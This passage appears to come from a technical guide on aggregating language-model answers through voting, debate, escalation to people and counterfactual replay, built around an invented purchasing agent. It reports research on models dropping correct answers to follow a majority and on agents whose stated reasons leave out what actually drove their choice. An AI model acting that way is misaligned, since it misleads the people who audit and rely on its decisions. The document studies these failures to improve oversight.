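The effective-number formula fits best where models estimate quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applied it to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities nobody can look up. Fifteen open-weight models gave 2.51 million answers, with each error measured in powers of ten. Single answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.591, so thirty of them count as 1.65 independent estimates, compared with 1.10 for thirty answers from one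 model.

Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this shared tendency explained a median of only 17% of the error that a model repeated when asked the same question again. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the repeated error either. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so the figures may differ for frontier models.

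### Why another experiment found little overlap

Tan and colleagues, whose work on self-consistent errors was discussed earlier, found what appears to be the opposite. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. They concluded that such errors rarely overlap between models.

Much of the conflict comes from what each percentage is a percentage of. Consider an invented record of 1,000 past orders, on which the purchasing agent is right 80% of the time and a partner model 70%:

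| | Partner right | Partner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 640 | 160 |
| Agent wrong | 60 | 140 |

On 84 of the 140 orders that both get wrong, they choose the same supplier. Suppose also that the agent repeats one wrong choice in every sample on 100 orders, and that the partner repeats the same choice in every sample on 10 of those. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use yet another base, namely all cases in which at least one model is wrong. The same two models then give very different figures:

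| Measure of overlap | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong choice, when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 84 of 140 | 60% |
| Same wrong choice, when at least one is wrong (Tieman and Markou) | 84 of 360 | 23% |
| Partner always repeats the agent's self-consistent error (Tan and colleagues) | 10 of 100 | 10% |

The tasks also differed. Tan and colleagues used questions with free-form answers, which can be wrong in many ways, while the leaderboards offered a short list of options. A purchasing decision is closer to the leaderboards, since a choice among three suppliers has only two wrong answers. Tan and colleagues also reported the overlap for one pair of models from different families, in which Llama was five times the size of Qwen. A larger model may know the answer to many questions that a smaller one gets wrong. Their result shows that a well-chosen second model can expose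 many stable errors, but it doesn't show that the members of a typical panel err independently.

The most useful figure for a buyer who uses the partner to flag possible errors is the share of the agent's errors on which the partner chooses differently, here 116 of 200, or 58%. The partner also disagrees on 160 orders that the agent gets right. If the buyer checks all 276 disagreements and accepts the other 724 orders, 84 of the accepted orders are wrong, an error rate of 11.6%, compared with 20% for the agent alone. So a partner too weak to improve a vote can still help find errors, though it also raises many false alarms.

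### Learning how much weight each answer deserves

A majority vote gives every model the same weight on every question. Learned aggregation instead uses cases with known answers to train a rule for combining the models' choices. The simplest rule is a lookup table. For each pattern of answers, such as yes from three particular models and no from two others, it gives the answer that was most often right in those cases. Five models can produce only 32 patterns of yes/no answers, but twelve can produce 4,096, many of which rarely or never appear in the training cases. When Turkmen and colleagues used such a table, the error rate therefore rose again once the panel grew too large for the data.

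Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a more elaborate rule on three small open-weight models. The rule's inputs included how similar the answers were, how confident each model was, and how well each model had done on that type of question. The best version was 8.1 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote and 4.6 points more accurate than the best single model. The evidence is thin because each of the four benchmarks had only 200 test questions. Kallem also reports drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which was published with only 817, so the result needs to be independently replicated.

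These gains are consistent with the poor record of voting, because a majority vote discards information about which model tends to be right when they disagree, and a trained rule recovers some of it. But Kallem's rule can only choose among the models' answers. If all three models pick B, the most it can do is give B a low probability, which would help the buyer if low scores led to a check.

#### The cross-model probe

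Another model can also help without giving an answer of its own. A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is wrong from a model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes text. Tan and colleagues found that probes on the model that wrote the answer did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. They therefore had a separate verifier model read the question and answer, and trained another probe on its hidden states. The combined error score is

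(1 − λ) × score from the original model + λ × score from the verifier,

with the weight λ chosen on validation data.

The researchers measured success by the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. When they trained and tested on the same set of questions, adding the verifier raised this figure by 0.015 to 0.082 on self-consistent errors. In a separate comparison using answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama3.1-70B as verifier. The verifier's probe alone reached 0.874, so nearly all of that gain came from having a larger model read the answer. The method requires labelled answers for training and hidden states from both models, which most commercial services don't provide.

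### What diversity measures predict

Labelled cases are expensive, so a buyer might hope to choose a panel by a simple measure of how different the models are. Kim (2026, not the Kim of the leaderboard study) tested that idea in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* on all 31,900 possible panels of two to four models from a pool of 30. A majority vote beat the best member in 10% of three-model panels. The share rose to 19% when the best member was chosen on half of the questions and compared with the vote on the other half.

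Most of the five diversity measures turned out to be largely measures of ability. One of them counts the questions that a pair does not both get right. Across panels of three, it had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so a buyer who maximised it would mostly be collecting weak models. Two other common measures are tied together by arithmetic. For any pair,

average error rate = share both get wrong + ½ × share only one gets right.

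In the purchasing record, the two models' average error rate (25%) equals the rate at which both are wrong (14%) plus half the rate at which they disagree (22%). At a fixed average accuracy, more disagreement always means fewer joint errors, so these can't count as separate evidence.

After Kim controlled for the accuracy of the best member and the average member, the share of joint errors was the measure most stably related to the benefit of voting. Panels with more joint errors gained less, with a rank correlation of −0.43. Joint errors were still a poor basis for picking winning panels, because they ranked a winning panel above a losing one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking.

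Tieman and Markou propose a measure of similarity between models that needs no answer key. They collect many open-ended responses from two models and compress the texts separately and together. If joint compression saves a lot of space, the texts have patterns in common. They then correct for how often each character code appears, so that the measure reflects the order of the text. Across 38 models, pairs with less similar patterns had fewer wrong answers in common on ten benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controls for ability and similarity of meaning. Difference in meaning alone predicted almost nothing. The measure could help a buyer shorten a list of candidates, but the correlation is too modest for it to replace a test on real decisions.

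### Choosing the members

Accuracy is the most important criterion for choosing which models to ask. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if the models err independently, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. Correlated errors change the best choice only moderately. On the medical questions, they started with the most accurate model and repeatedly added the one that supplied the most information about the right answer beyond what the chosen models already gave. Five models selected this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. Avoiding similar models more aggressively brought in weak ones, and the error rate was around 17.3%. The best single model had an error rate of about 16.9% in one of the runs, so most of these panels improved on it little or not at all, despite using five times as many calls.

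Ali explains when a weaker partner helps. Call an order a rescue if the partner is right and the agent wrong, and a risk if the agent is right and the partner wrong. The risks always exceed the rescues by exactly the gap in accuracy, here 160 − 60 = 100 orders. A combined vote converts only some of each:

change in accuracy ≈ α × rescues − γ × risks.

Ali estimated α at 0.34 and γ at 0.17 from 3,000 science questions. Ten open-weight models each answered 24 times, and the weaker partner held 40% of the vote. At the estimated rates, the partner in the purchasing record would lower accuracy by about 0.6 points. A stronger partner with the same 60 rescues but only 80 risks would raise it by about 0.7. Of the 45 pairs tested, 20 gained on these questions, 11 on a set of 198 science questions, and 7 on digital forensics tasks, where the gaps in accuracy were large.

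The usual correlation between two models' right and wrong answers predicted these gains poorly, because it can't reach 1 when the models differ in accuracy. Ali's adjusted version equals 1 minus the ratio of actual rescues to those expected if errors were independent. The purchasing record has 60 rescues, and independent errors would give 0.7 × 200 = 140, so the adjusted correlation is 1 − 60/140, or 0.57. The adjusted version predicted gains well on the large science set but not reliably on the others, and Ali got steadier predictions by combining it with the accuracy gap.

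To choose a panel for the purchasing agent, a buyer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect past orders and calculate the right supplier for each. A model should not supply the labels, because Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge marks errors it shares as correct.
2. Run every candidate separately on the same orders. Record the chosen supplier, not just whether it was right, and count unusable answers. When Kim dropped questions that some model had failed to answer in a readable form, the remaining ones were easier.
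3. Start with the most accurate candidate. For each possible partner, count the rescues, the risks and the orders on which both chose the same wrong supplier.
4. Compare partners of similar accuracy with one another, so that a weak model doesn't look valuable merely because it disagrees often.
5. Fix the panel and its voting rule, then test it against its best member on fresh orders.

The last comparison needs more cases than the buyer might expect. Suppose that on 300 fresh orders the panel corrects 12 of the best member's errors but replaces 7 of its right choices with wrong ones. The net gain is 5 orders, with a standard error of about √(12 + 7), or 4.4. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 4 orders to a gain of about 14, so the buyer can't yet say the panel is better. The buyer should also list the orders on which every member chose the same flawed supplier, because no vote among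 those members will correct them.

### Adding people to the panel

A person who works out expected costs by hand may not favour low prices as the models do. People are therefore natural candidates to ask as well, but Ali cites a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The outcome depended on the type of task and on how well the people and the AI each performed alone. A buyer should therefore test a person in the same way as a model, and have that person choose before seeing any model's answer.

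Suppose an employee is right on 70% of the 1,000 orders, like the partner model, but errs independently of the agent. The employee and the agent are then both wrong on 60 orders, instead of 140 with the partner model. If they again choose the same wrong supplier on 60% of those, 36 wrong choices pass without a disagreement, down from 84. The employee exposes 82% of the agent's errors, compared with 58% for the partner model. However, the employee also disagrees with 240 of the agent's correct choices, up from 160, and someone has to check those too.

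## Letting models discuss, and deciding when to involve a person

When the members of a panel answer separately and disagree, someone still has to find out who is right. Many developers let the models try to settle it themselves. In a multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one model, read each other's answers and reasons before they answer again. For the supplier case, a debate would go like this:

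1. Each agent reads the table of prices and risks, then names a supplier and gives a reason. No agent sees another's answer.
2. A program sends every agent the others' choices and reasons.
3. Each agent answers the original question again and may change its choice.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then takes the most frequent choice.

Suppose two agents first choose A, the right answer, and three choose B. One of the first two may point out that B's extra risk of delay adds 9,000 to the expected cost, and the others may recalculate. Or three true remarks about B's low price may persuade the two agents that chose A to switch. A buyer needs to know which happens more often.

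### A model in which discussion changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe a debate mathematically. Their model works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per option. An agent draws a ball to decide its answer. After each round it adds one ball for every answer it saw, including its own. If αₖ is the number of balls for option k, then

probability of answering k = αₖ / (sum of α over all options),

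new αₖ = old αₖ + number of agents that answered k.

Suppose five agents all see one another's answers, and each starts with 4 balls for A and 6 for B. On average, two of the five answers will be A, so the expected share of A balls after one round is (4 + 2) / (10 + 5), or 40%, the same as before. The share can still change substantially in a single debate. If all five agents say A, it rises to 60%, and if all five say B, it falls to 27%. A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale.

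The proof requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to. Identical copies of one model that all read each other meet this condition. Each answer also adds one ball to the urn, whether the reason given for it is a correct calculation or a slogan. Because the theorem describes agents that respond only to how many others gave each answer, it can't show that good arguments are useless.

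The likely result of the final vote can change even when the average belief stays constant. In the urn example, B's chance of winning a five-agent vote falls from 68.3% to 67.5% after one round. The agents have now read the same answers and tend to err together, so voting favours the leading option slightly less.

#### Comparison with plain voting

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the first answers, using five copies of a small model each time. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of everyday reasoning, and judgments about which of two replies is better. The table shows average accuracy.

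| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of the same | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, one central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting did best on average, and longer discussions did worse than short ones. But Qwen's average after two rounds of discussion was lower than the vote's only because of the two mathematics sets. Discussion beat the vote by 1 to 3 points on medicine, on the judgments about replies, and on one of the everyday reasoning sets.

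The average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. Arithmetic fits the model less well, because discussion seems to have reduced accuracy there. The vote among Qwen agents scored 99% without discussion and 67% after three rounds, below the 81% that single agents averaged.

With a larger Qwen model of 32 billion parameters, the vote and two rounds of discussion scored almost the same on school mathematics, at 94.3% and 94.0%. When the small Qwen agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of discussion scored higher than the vote on medicine (84.2% against 82.4%) but lower on school mathematics (80.3% against 93.7%).

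### Tilting the discussion towards the right answer

If discussion neither helps nor hurts because every answer counts equally, one remedy is to give better answers more influence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask each agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and they give more confident answers more weight. They prove that this raises the expected belief in the right answer if more confident answers are more often right.

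Suppose two agents answer A with confidence 9 and three answer B with confidence 5, and each answer adds its confidence divided by 10 in balls to the urn. A gains 1.8 balls and B gains 1.5, so A's share rises from 40% to 44%. If the confidence levels are swapped, A's share falls to 36%. Weighting by confidence therefore helps only on tasks where models are more confident when they are right, and a model that is most confident in the flawed option it tends to choose would make the debate worse.

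Untrained models often overstate their confidence, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report it accurately and to use other agents' reports. They also started each debate from more varied answers by sampling ten and keeping five that included as many different ones as possible. For Qwen, at least one of the five was right on 91% of questions, up from 79% with ordinary sampling. This raises the chance that an agent proposes the right answer, but it doesn't alter the martingale, and it discards the information in how often each answer came up.

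With both changes, Llama's accuracy on the GPQA questions was 35.2%, compared with 29.0% for a plain vote. Llama reached 35.0% when it started from the same varied answers and was trained to combine them without stated confidence. Most of the improvement on those questions may therefore come from the training and the varied start. Qwen's accuracy was 36.1% with both changes, 33.5% with a plain vote, and 35.3% with the varied start and training but no stated confidence.

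Another remedy removes the symmetry between agents. In Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, a leader answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if the token probabilities in its answer show uncertainty. The leader no longer listens to a group whose average belief matches its own, so the martingale theorem doesn't apply. That alone doesn't make the discussion useful. Yoa and colleagues prove that accuracy rises by at least

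P(leader is uncertain) × ρ × δ,

where ρ is the chance that a consulted agent has the right answer and δ is the improvement when the leader reads it. If the leader is uncertain on 30% of orders, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the gain is at least 3 percentage points. The proof assumes that consulting agents that are all wrong does no harm on average. Experiments on conformity give reason to doubt that. A leader that is confidently wrong also never consults anyone, so this design can't correct a strong pull towards B.

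Choi and colleagues tried treating the majority answer as correct. Under one rule, agents whose answer matched the majority kept it, and under the other, each agent copied the majority with a probability of 30%. Both rules raised average accuracy after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, close to the result of a plain vote. In the supplier case, where the majority is usually wrong, either rule would help B.

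### Agreement without better answers

In experiments by Qu and colleagues and by Soffer and colleagues, models abandoned right answers when staged peers gave wrong ones. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) tracked agreement during a real debate. Seven models from different providers judged whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct, first alone and then in three rounds. In each round, every model read the other six models' verdicts, each with up to 400 characters of reasoning. Shu ran the code against a full set of tests to determine which verdicts were right.

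One round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, and by the third round it was 99.3%. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and all of those verdicts were unanimous, so dissent no longer flagged any of the errors.

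These figures cover the 291 pieces of code for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. The missing pieces were harder to judge. Of those lost in the first round of discussion, 31% had begun with a 4–3 split, compared with 4% of those that remained. Most of the losses involved one judge, and the panel without that judge showed the same jump in agreement.

Shu then changed what the judges saw before their second verdict. The next table covers the 280 pieces of code with usable answers in all conditions.

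| What each judge saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first verdicts) | 43.2% |
| A request to take a second careful look, with no peers | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| The peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the agreement appeared even when the judges had no peers. The judges changed about the same number of verdicts in every condition, so the peers mainly affected which way the verdicts changed. In the real debate, 96% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judges were shown, and 90% still did when that majority was random. The written reasons added only 4.3 points to agreement. Longer arguments might persuade more, since the judges read short excerpts and had to keep their own answers brief.

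The seven judges varied widely in susceptibility. One changed 0.7% of its verdicts after reading real peers' answers, and another changed 26.1%. The judges' ranking was almost the same with random peers, so a buyer could use invented peer answers as a cheap test before choosing agents for a debate.

#### When to look for disagreement

A buyer who wants to use disagreement as a warning has to record it before the discussion starts. Even then, the warning is only moderately useful. In Shu's 291 cases, 60% of the verdicts were split, and these included two thirds of the errors. The majority was wrong in 9% of the split cases and 7% of the unanimous ones, so sending every split case to a person would have been little better than choosing cases at random.

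Narrow splits were a more useful warning of error. Across all 600 pieces of code, the first vote was wrong in 35% of 4–3 splits and 14.5% of other cases. Escalating only the 98 narrow splits would have caught about 34 of the 107 errors.

Outside checks also need to come early. Shu replaced each judge's vote in turn with the result of running a fifth of the tests. One vote can change a seven-member majority only if the split is 4–3. Replacing a vote before the discussion changed the outcome in 8 of 2,037 trials, correctly each time, though all eight concerned the same two pieces of code. Replacing one after any round of discussion changed no outcomes. Whatever the timing, a buyer who can calculate expected cost shouldn't treat the result as one vote among seven, because it settles the question.

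### Misinformed and persuasive peers

A debate can also spread misinformation that reached only one agent. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents discussed questions after one had received misinformation. Debate was never significantly better than a majority vote among agents with the same exposure, and on a set of ethics questions it was worse for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 points. In a debate, the misinformed agent can persuade the others, who would otherwise outvote it.

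The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than other dissenters. Agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer about as often as they adopted an uninformed dissenter's. It had more influence because it dissented more often and because of when it spoke. Having all agents answer at the same time can reduce the effect of speaking order. Debate did better than voting only when most of the agents were misinformed, because a vote was then unlikely to produce the right answer.

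A model that gives in can give as its reason that most of the others disagreed. In one of Shu's debates, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection and wrote that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". Similarly, in the supplier case, an agent could work out that A has the lower expected cost and then choose B because most of the other agents did. A person who read only the last round would not see the calculation.

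### Protecting a correct minority

Agents in a debate should accept corrections from a majority that is right and resist a majority that is wrong. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measures both with agents based on Qwen3-8B. In ordinary debate on school mathematics, agents in a wrong minority adopted the majority's right answer 65% of the time, but agents in a right minority gave in to a wrong majority 43% of the time. Agents trained to choose whom to consult and how to respond adopted the right answer 84% of the time and gave in to the wrong one 12.5% of the time. Accuracy on the mathematics questions rose only from 93.5% to 94.0%, because few answers were wrong to begin with. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it rose from 69% to 81%.

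Resisting the majority isn't enough on its own to improve accuracy. Another method in the same comparison, CortexDebate, cut harmful conformity on a harder mathematics set from 51% to 23%, but accuracy fell from 76% to 69%. Its agents also accepted fewer corrections from majorities that were right.

A program can instead leave the debate alone and overrule the vote afterwards. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three models from different companies on 1,754 questions. The final vote split 2–1 on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them (25.5%), so always siding with the dissenter would be a poor rule. A rule for overruling the majority helps only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

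He and colleagues trained a classifier on 22 features of each debate, such as whether the dissenter had held its position throughout and whether the majority had introduced new arguments. Among the classifier's reversals that changed whether the answer was correct, 81.2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Using a language model to judge the same debates lowered accuracy overall. They conclude that this judge had the same blind spots as the debaters. The classifier also depends partly on a language model, because GPT-4o supplied eight of the 22 features. It needs past debates with known answers, and it never intervenes when the vote is unanimous.

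#### Comparing arguments where they diverge

A judge that reads whole debates has to find the decisive disagreement in a lot of text. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) narrow the task in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. Their program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings to form a tree. Where the tree branches, a language model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with better support.

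In the supplier case, every agent might start by listing the prices and risks. The next step would be to multiply each risk by 50,000 in one branch and to note that B has the lowest price in the other. The model judging the branches would compare those two steps against the task's goal, without needing to weigh the agents' longer explanations. If three agents made the same remark about price, it would appear as a single branch.

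Yang and colleagues trained the judging model on pairs of right and wrong branches with varying numbers of supporters, to make it less likely to choose a branch just because it had more supporters. The table shows how often each method answered school mathematics problems correctly.

| Method | Majority was right | Only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Language model judging the full arguments | 89.6% | 6.7% |
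| Comparison at the branches | 97.3% | 65.4% |

The branch comparison loses 2.7% of the cases the majority gets right and recovers 65.4% of those that only a minority gets right. It therefore beats majority voting if there is at least one minority-correct case for every 24 majority-correct cases. On AMC competition problems, it kept 91.7% of the majority-correct cases and recovered 81.8% of the minority-correct ones, so it needs about one for every ten. On average it scored about 3 points higher than majority voting, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on school mathematics with the strongest of the small models tested. If every agent follows the same flawed reasoning, the tree has no branches to compare.

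### A rule for when to escalate

Agents that unanimously choose B leave no minority to protect, but they may differ in how sure they are. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use those differences to decide between acting and escalation, which means handing the decision to a person. Their rule is based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. It works as follows:

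1. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and a program averages them.
2. For n past cases with known answers, the program calculates a score of 1 minus the average probability given to the right option.
3. The user chooses a tolerated miss rate α. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, the program keeps every option with an average probability of at least 1 − q.
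5. If exactly one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole case.

Suppose the buyer has 19 past orders and accepts a miss rate of 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9, or 18. If the 18th score is 0.70, the cutoff is 0.30. Three agents then give these invented probabilities for a new order:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
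| Agent 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Agent 2 | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Agent 3 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Average | 32% | 62% | 7% |

All three agents rank B first, so a vote would be unanimous. But A's average is also above the cutoff, so the rule keeps both A and B as candidates and sends the order to a person. If the agents had been more confident, with averages of 10% for A and 85% for B, only B would have remained and the system would have ordered from the wrong supplier.

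The cutoff works because, if the new order comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place among the 20 scores. It has at least an 18/20 chance of falling at or below the 18th of the old scores. The right supplier therefore stays in the set at least 90% of the time, even if the agents' stated probabilities are badly calibrated. Poor probabilities only make the sets larger and escalation more frequent.

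#### What the rule caught

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 4,158 ten-option questions from eight professional fields, with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B as the agents. The models gave first answers and then debated for three rounds. They initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of those (23.9%) they ended up all agreeing on a wrong answer. They reached a wrong consensus on 586 questions in total, including those on which they had agreed on a wrong answer from the start.

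With a miss rate of 5%, the rule left more than one option in 81.9% of the 586 cases where the models had agreed on a wrong answer, so it would have sent about 480 of them to a person. It would also have sent 31.9% of the 3,434 cases where the models had agreed on the right answer, or about 1,095. Excluding cases where the rule left no option, about 4% of the unanimous answers not sent to a person were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers before the rule was applied.

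The totals hide large differences between fields:

| Field | Wrong consensus escalated | Right consensus escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Psychology | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |

In law, the rule escalated nearly everything, so it did little to separate wrong answers from right ones. In mathematics, it let through most cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer. This is consistent with its target, because the models were accurate enough there to meet a 5% miss rate with little escalation. The rule best distinguished sound from unsound agreement in chemistry and physics. A buyer should look at results for each type of order, since a good overall figure can come mostly from escalating nearly every order of the difficult types.

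A much simpler rule, escalating whenever the leading option's average probability was below 95%, did about as well. It escalated 79.4% of the wrong consensus decisions and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method caught about 15 more errors than this rule but also escalated about 175 more sound decisions. Thresholds tuned on the past cases caught 79.7% and 80.0% of the errors. The conformal method's advantages are its guarantee and the short list of candidates it gives the reviewer.

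#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average over all cases. With a miss rate of 10%, the right supplier may be missing from 100 of 1,000 sets. If the system handles 500 of the 1,000 orders alone and all 100 misses fall among them, it chooses wrongly on 20% of those orders, even though the guarantee still holds. The buyer therefore has to measure the error rate among automated orders separately.

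The guarantee also applies only to a round fixed in advance. Acting as soon as one option remains saves computing, but it gives the system several chances to settle on a wrong answer. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, this shortcut was still 90% to 97% accurate across the eight fields on cases it settled before the final round, compared with 68% to 95% for stopping at the first unanimous answer. The shortcut was more accurate because it left more cases to people. In law, it reached a single option on only 6.2% of questions.

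Finally, the past cases must resemble the new ones. Wang and colleagues ensured this by randomly splitting each field's questions in half, using one half to set the cutoff and the other for testing. A company can't do this with future orders, so it needs fresh labelled orders and a new cutoff when a new kind of part appears or the model is updated.

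## Logging decisions and replaying them with one fact changed

Voting, debate and escalation happen before an order goes out. After the purchasing agent has ordered from B, its owner may still want to know why, and the agent's remark about the low price is weak evidence of its reason. If the owner kept a complete record, a program can do a counterfactual replay, which runs the decision again with one fact changed, such as the customer ratings, and everything else held fixed.

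A counterfactual audit log records a decision in enough detail to replay it, along with the results of the replays. The term has no settled meaning, and several similar terms mean other things. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record of events and decisions over a system's whole life. Such a record need not include replays. tianpan.co's *Counterfactual Logging* (2026) describes storing enough of last month's requests to run them through a newer model, so the model changes and the facts stay the same. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) describes a counterfactual explanation as a minimal change to the input that would alter the decision. Replays can help find such a change, but they can also show that a change has no effect.

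### What the record must contain

| Item to record | In the supplier case | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, including standing instructions | The goal of lowest expected cost and the 50,000 cost of a delay | Nobody can tell which standard applied |
| Options and their order | A, B, C | An effect of position can look like an effect of the changed fact |
| Retrieved data | The prices, risks and ratings on the day of the order | The replay uses today's figures |
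| Tool results, word for word | The delivery database's reply | The model reads something it never saw before |
| Messages from other agents | A colleague agent's vote for B | Nobody can test the influence of that vote |
| Model version and sampling settings | Exact version name, temperature, reasoning effort | A change of model can look like an effect of the fact |
| Choice and stated reason | B, "lowest price" | There is nothing to compare with the replay |

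Tool results are easy to lose. tianpan.co describes a team that stored its model's replies in full but only a one-line summary of each tool result. When the team replayed those requests on a new model, the output made no sense wherever the original model had used a tool.

Software can capture this material automatically. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes an open-source recorder he built. It stores what an agent sent and received over the network instead of relying on the agent's own logs, and it signs each record so that later tampering can be detected. By default, the agent keeps running when the recorder has an error, which avoids interrupting the business but can leave gaps in the record. The owner should therefore check that a record is complete before trusting a replay.

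Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, scored four sets of agent records on whether twelve fields held enough evidence to reconstruct a decision. The scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 on a scale of 0 to 1, and no record met all the conditions for a replay. Four sets are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but a company that plans to replay decisions should try replaying a few before it needs to.

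### What a hosted model makes impossible

A provider can change a hosted model's parameters or request routing without telling users. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore treats a later rerun as a new experiment, not a reproduction. Some services also don't accept a seed and hide the model's reasoning. Even with a perfect record of the prompt, users can't recover the random draws that produced the original answer.

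Replay still works as a comparison, because the original and changed versions of the order both run on the current model. But the result describes the current model, which may treat the order differently than the model did in May. To detect such a change, the owner can keep a few reference orders and regularly measure how often the model chooses each option. If B's share of 200 runs falls from 60% in May to 35% in October, the drop is 25 points plus or minus 9, and an October replay is a poor guide to choices made in May. Alternating between the two versions of the order during a replay prevents an unannounced update from affecting only one of them.

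### The procedure

1. Select decisions. A random sample shows how common a hidden influence is. The owner can add costly or suspicious orders but should report them separately.
2. Rebuild the original input from the log and list the facts to test, including some that the stated reason does not mention.
3. Change one fact. A program then compares the two inputs and stops if anything else differs.
4. Run each version many times in fresh conversations.
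5. Subtract one share from the other and calculate the interval, as with invented test cases.
6. Compare the effect with the reason in the log and with the reasons from the reruns.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, show how step 3 can work. They studied which web pages a GPT-5.4 search agent cited in its answers. For each replay, they rebuilt the whole recorded conversation, changed the order or the text of certain pages, and had the model regenerate only the final answer. A program compared the two versions and blocked any run with an undeclared change, and all 452 runs passed this check.

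Their results also show that reading a log can't replace replaying it. In the original records, the agent cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a search and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. When Selvam and Ghosh moved the same page above or below a competitor, the citation rate differed by about 8 percentage points, and in a separate confirmation test the difference was zero. The two comparisons used different pages and moves, so the gap between them doesn't measure the error exactly. But because search engines put better pages first, a log alone can't separate the effect of a page's quality from the effect of its position.

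### The supplier case

To test whether the irrelevant customer ratings influenced the agent, the owner runs the original decision 200 times and a version without ratings 200 times. These results are invented:

| Version | Runs that chose B | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Ratings hidden | 30 of 200 | 15% |

The effect is 45 points, plus or minus about 8. The stated reason included only the price, so it left out a fact that changed the choice. The owner can check whether this omission is typical by reading the reasons from the 120 reruns that chose B. If only three of them mention the rating, the omission is typical.

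The owner can't know whether the rating changed the choice in the run that placed the order, since that run might have chosen B anyway. But B's share fell from 60% to 15% without the ratings, so at least 75% of the runs that chose B would have chosen another supplier, no matter how the random draws in the two versions are matched. If all of B's lost share goes to A, the average expected cost falls from 104,000 to 101,750 per order.

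Replay can also reveal a fact that the agent ignores. If the agent still picks B 60% of the time when B's risk of delay drops to 2%, low enough to make B the right choice, it is giving the risk too little weight, even if it cites reliability as its reason.

#### Why one rerun is not enough

If the owner ran each version only once, the two answers would differ 57% of the time. That looks like a strong effect until one compares two runs of the unchanged original, which differ 48% of the time. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, correct for this by subtracting the ordinary disagreement:

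corrected change = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within each version.

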